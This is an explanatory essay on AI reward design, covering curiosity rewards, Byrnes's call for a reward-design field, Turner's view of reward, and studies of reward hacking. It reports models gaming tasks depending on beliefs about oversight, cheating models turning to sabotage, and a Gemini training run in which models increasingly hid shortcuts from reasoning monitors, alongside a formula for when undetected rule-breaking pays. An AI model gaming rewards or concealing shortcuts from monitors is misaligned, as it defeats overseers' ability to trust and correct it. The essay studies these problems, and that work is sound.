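| Knowing the position of every atom in the solar system | Empty the solar system, leaving nothing to be wrong about | The robot facing the blank wall |
| Complexity, as information theory defines it | Replace humans with random noise | The robot watching static |
| Knowledge of things that already exist | Stop people having children, who would complicate matters | A simulated news service left with one type of user |

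Alexander admits that the noise scenario is exaggerated. A better formula could also prevent some of these failures, since Orseau and colleagues' information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. But their proofs cover an ideal reasoner, and even a perfect version of that agent would have no reason to protect people from its experiments.

Alexander's argument about reversibility depends least on guesses about what an AI would find interesting. Designers can order an AI that follows orders to be curious and later tell it to stop, but if they make curiosity its final goal, they may not be able to change their minds. Alexander adds that developers can test an order-following AI on ordinary office work long before it becomes dangerous, while a purely curious one gives them fewer chances to do this. Both points assume that developers can make an AI follow orders, which Alexander regards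 as an unsolved problem. Alexander does not object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this is not the whole plan for safety.

A company also has to train its stated mission into its model. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The episode shows that a company's description of its aims is poor evidence of what its model will do. It is not a test of maximal curiosity, because nobody had trained Grok on that goal alone.

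### Learning without valuing it

A capable AI will probably need to investigate things, but it does not follow that it will enjoy discovery or have anything like the human drive to investigate. Some people hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI will become curious anyway, because it has to learn. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares argues that this hope confuses three meanings of curiosity: the enjoyment people take in it for its own sake, the evolved drive that makes them investigate, and the investigating itself, such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it makes sense.

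Soares compares this with survival. Even without fearing death, an AI with the goal of fetching coffee can work out that it has a reason to avoid being hit by a truck, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked.

The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose a reward of 10 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and the agent may open only one. Guessing earns 5 on average and knowing the answer earns 10, so the agent should give up as much as 5 to find out. It should give up nothing for a fact that would not affect its choice, however surprising the fact is. Such an agent explores only when exploring helps with the task, so it would keep humans around as objects of study only while studying them served some other goal.

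The separate task policy that Schäfer and colleagues trained is a simple version of such an agent. A commenter on Soares's post goes further, arguing that a population of AIs that share their experience might not need individual curiosity. Each could commit stubbornly to one hypothesis, and the shared model would learn from whichever succeeded.

Another commenter objects that Soares's argument describes a finished superintelligence, not how one is developed. The commenter argues that a curiosity drive is an effective way to improve an agent that can't yet plan its own learning, so developers may build one in. The experiments with sparse rewards partly support this, because agents without a bonus often found no reward. But in Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, a fixed bonus hurt about as often as it helped, so such a drive does not seem necessary for learning. Even if developers build one in,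 Soares's conclusion that usefulness alone will not produce a love of learning still holds.

### Whether reward functions need a field of their own

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes points out how much an agent's behaviour depends on a few lines of code. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were swapped, the same program would become very good at losing. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The intrinsic rewards give a subtler example, since taking the absolute value of a change in error was enough to make the static attractive to the robot.

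Byrnes's example of why the problem is hard compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds sensible and the second sounds dangerous, but in practice they are the same penalty, because the system can punish only the lies it detects. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the incentive explicit. Breaking a rule brings more expected reward whenever

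gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, breaking the rule is worthwhile if the monitor detects fewer than 20% of violations. If training teaches the agent to evade the monitor, so that detection falls from 30% to 10%, the same penalty no longer deters violations. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but do not remove the incentive.

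Byrnes applies this kind of scrutiny to *The Era of Experience* (2025), an essay in which David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines measurements from the world, with user feedback guiding the combination. For someone who wants to get fitter, the measurements might include heart rate, sleep and steps. If people show concern about the results, the system adjusts the reward.

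Byrnes calls this analysis "cursory and flawed", though still better than most researchers' lack of any proposal. The agent would care about the user's feedback rather than the user, so it could do well by manipulating the user or hiding the signs of concern that would change its reward. Correcting the reward after each failure works as long as people can see the failures and undo them, but a capable agent could learn to behave well until it was in a position to do something irreversible.

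Some of the field that Byrnes wants already exists. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* examines how experts replace a sparse measure of success with a denser reward, usually by informal trial and error. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a method that treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of the reward they intended. For instance, if the designer had tested a reward for prediction error only in rooms without a screen, the robot could treat that reward as unreliable when it faces a screen showing static. This earlier work weakens the claim that reward design is neglected, but its findings also suggest that reward design needs more attention.

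Byrnes supports the wider case by comparing people, who can learn to drive in a week or so, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters on Byrnes's post reply that people start with years of experience of the world and drive on roads adapted over a century to human abilities, so the human reward function may explain little of the difference. They are probably right, but their reply affects Byrnes's forecast about which kind of AI will succeed more than the argument about rewards. Developers already train language models by reinforcement learning, so rewards matter whether or not a new kind of agent replaces these models.

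A stronger reply is that a reward can't be judged apart from the learner it is paired with. Linke and colleagues found that the same reward, based on changes in the learner's weights, led an agent toward noise with one learner and away from it with another. A field devoted only to reward functions could miss such effects, so it would have to study rewards and learners together.

Others would keep the reward simple or automate its design. In a comment on Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design*, one reader proposes a risk-averse reward that is simple enough to verify, with a proof that higher expected reward always means higher expected utility. Squared prediction error is about as simple as a reward can be, yet it sends the robot to the static. Such a proof also has to assume that its utility is the one people want. Automated search has a similar problem because it needs something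 to count. The box-opening experiments could count food, but there is no such count for honesty or concern for people.

Byrnes's main source of optimism is the human brain. Its reward function, which Byrnes places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, includes pain and hunger but also produces compassion in many people. *Reward Function Design* treats this as evidence that suitable reward functions exist. The evidence is incomplete, since people with much the same drives can also be cruel, and upbringing also affects how people turn out. Byrnes presents the research as a way to find out whether a reward could make an AI care about people, and would find it useful even if the answer were no.

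### Reward and what an agent pursues

Even a perfect reward function would not determine the trained agent's motivation. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes designing a reward from designing a motivation. If designers could specify the right motivation exactly, they could use it as the reward, but the agent might still learn a different goal that also fit the training. They might do better to build the motivation directly into the agent's planner instead of using a reward.

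The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. In the usual algorithms, training uses reward to determine which of the agent's tendencies to strengthen. This does not make the agent want reward, any more than it makes the agent want large weight updates.

The robot's behaviour agent, a gradient bandit, chooses actions using its stored preferences, without predicting how much reward each action will bring. If the designer froze those preferences after training and stopped computing the reward, the robot would still face the gauge as before.

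If the designer adds a switch that sets the reward to 1,000, an agent that plans for reward and knows about the switch will press it at once. This is why Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box. The gradient bandit does not plan for reward, and its preference for the switch changes only through training. That preference falls slightly each time another action earns more than the running average. But with β = 0.25, a single press would raise it by about 250, and the robot would then do almost nothing else.

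Much therefore depends on how likely the first press is. If the chance is one in a million per step, the robot has about a 5% chance of pressing the switch at least once within 50,000 steps. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is over 99%. A bonus for unfamiliar actions raises this probability by design, so a low chance of a first press protects a curious agent less than an incurious one.

A more capable agent might protect its own values. In a story that Turner accepted as plausible, training for human approval first strengthens honest behaviour. The agent later realises that tricking people would also bring approval, and that getting approval this way would make it more inclined to trick them. Because it already values honesty, it avoids such situations. One objection is that training in complicated environments also strengthens a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which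 could lead the agent to try tricking people. The agent might refine this habit to exclude experiments that would obviously corrupt it, much as people can be curious about mathematics but not about crime. Whether training would produce this refinement is an empirical question.

Turner's argument holds for the gradient bandit but not for agents whose algorithm explicitly plans for reward. Large language models are harder to place, since training can shape a policy that has learned to reason about how its work will be scored. *Why do models task game* reports that how likely DeepSeek v4 Pro was to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A fixed habit would not respond to these beliefs. OpenAI has observed an increase in what it calls "metagaming", where a model reasons about feedback or oversight that exists outside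 the scenario it is in. OpenAI also notes that it may be hard to tell whether a model does this for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Training with similar flaws can also leave models with different dispositions. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in coding environments also became willing to commit sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models, they also learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some runs. Similarly, on a small scale, the same faulty check led one *Motif* agent to hallucinate the oracle and another to look for it.

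### Training on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning, so that what a model writes there can affect its reward. Google based its estimates on an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

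| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably cheating more than before, although anyone judging it by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating less than half as much. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms therefore fell much more sharply than even the openly discussed shortcuts did.

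In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model discussed shortcuts about as much at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop discussing them, although two runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The result fits Byrnes's comparison between lying and getting caught, but it does not show that the model wanted reward or decided to conceal anything. If a shortcut earns the same task reward whether or not the model mentions it, and mentioning it brings a penalty, training will make silent shortcuts more common relative to open ones. In a gradient bandit with one preference for silent shortcuts and one for open ones, a shift of only about 1.5 in the difference between the two preferences would produce the reported change in shares. A model that did plan to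 hide its shortcuts could also produce these figures.

Developers seem to be getting better at reducing cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The Gemini case is a reason to measure such progress by models' behaviour rather than by their own accounts of it.

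### From small agents to large models

Some results about intrinsic rewards apply to systems of any size because they follow from the reward formula. For example, the rewards for signed improvement on a fixed test set always add up to the first error minus the last. A formula that doesn't use the correct answer also gives the same reward for justified and unjustified confidence. Language models trained to agree with themselves eventually wrote the same answer to every question, so at least one kind of failure, seen in the robot with the blank wall, also occurs in networks with billions of weights.

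The rankings of rewards are much less likely to carry over to large models. Weight change did best with eight separate targets, each with its own weight and step size, whereas a large network shares its weights among many predictions. Small agents also have to find most exploits by chance. A language model may not have to, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about cheating, though that text also includes many explanations of why people disapprove of it.

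These experiments mostly cannot test for deception, because the robot does not know it has a designer and could not mislead one if it did. An experiment in which an agent watches static can show that a reward is faulty, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that understands its overseers would hide a fault from them.

Small experiments offer a known right answer. Linke and colleagues knew the true means, so they could see when sensible-looking behaviour came with poor predictions. Developers of large models seldom have such a reference. Google could count the silent shortcuts because it could recognise them in the solutions, regardless of what the model wrote. A similar count would be much harder to get for work that people cannot check.
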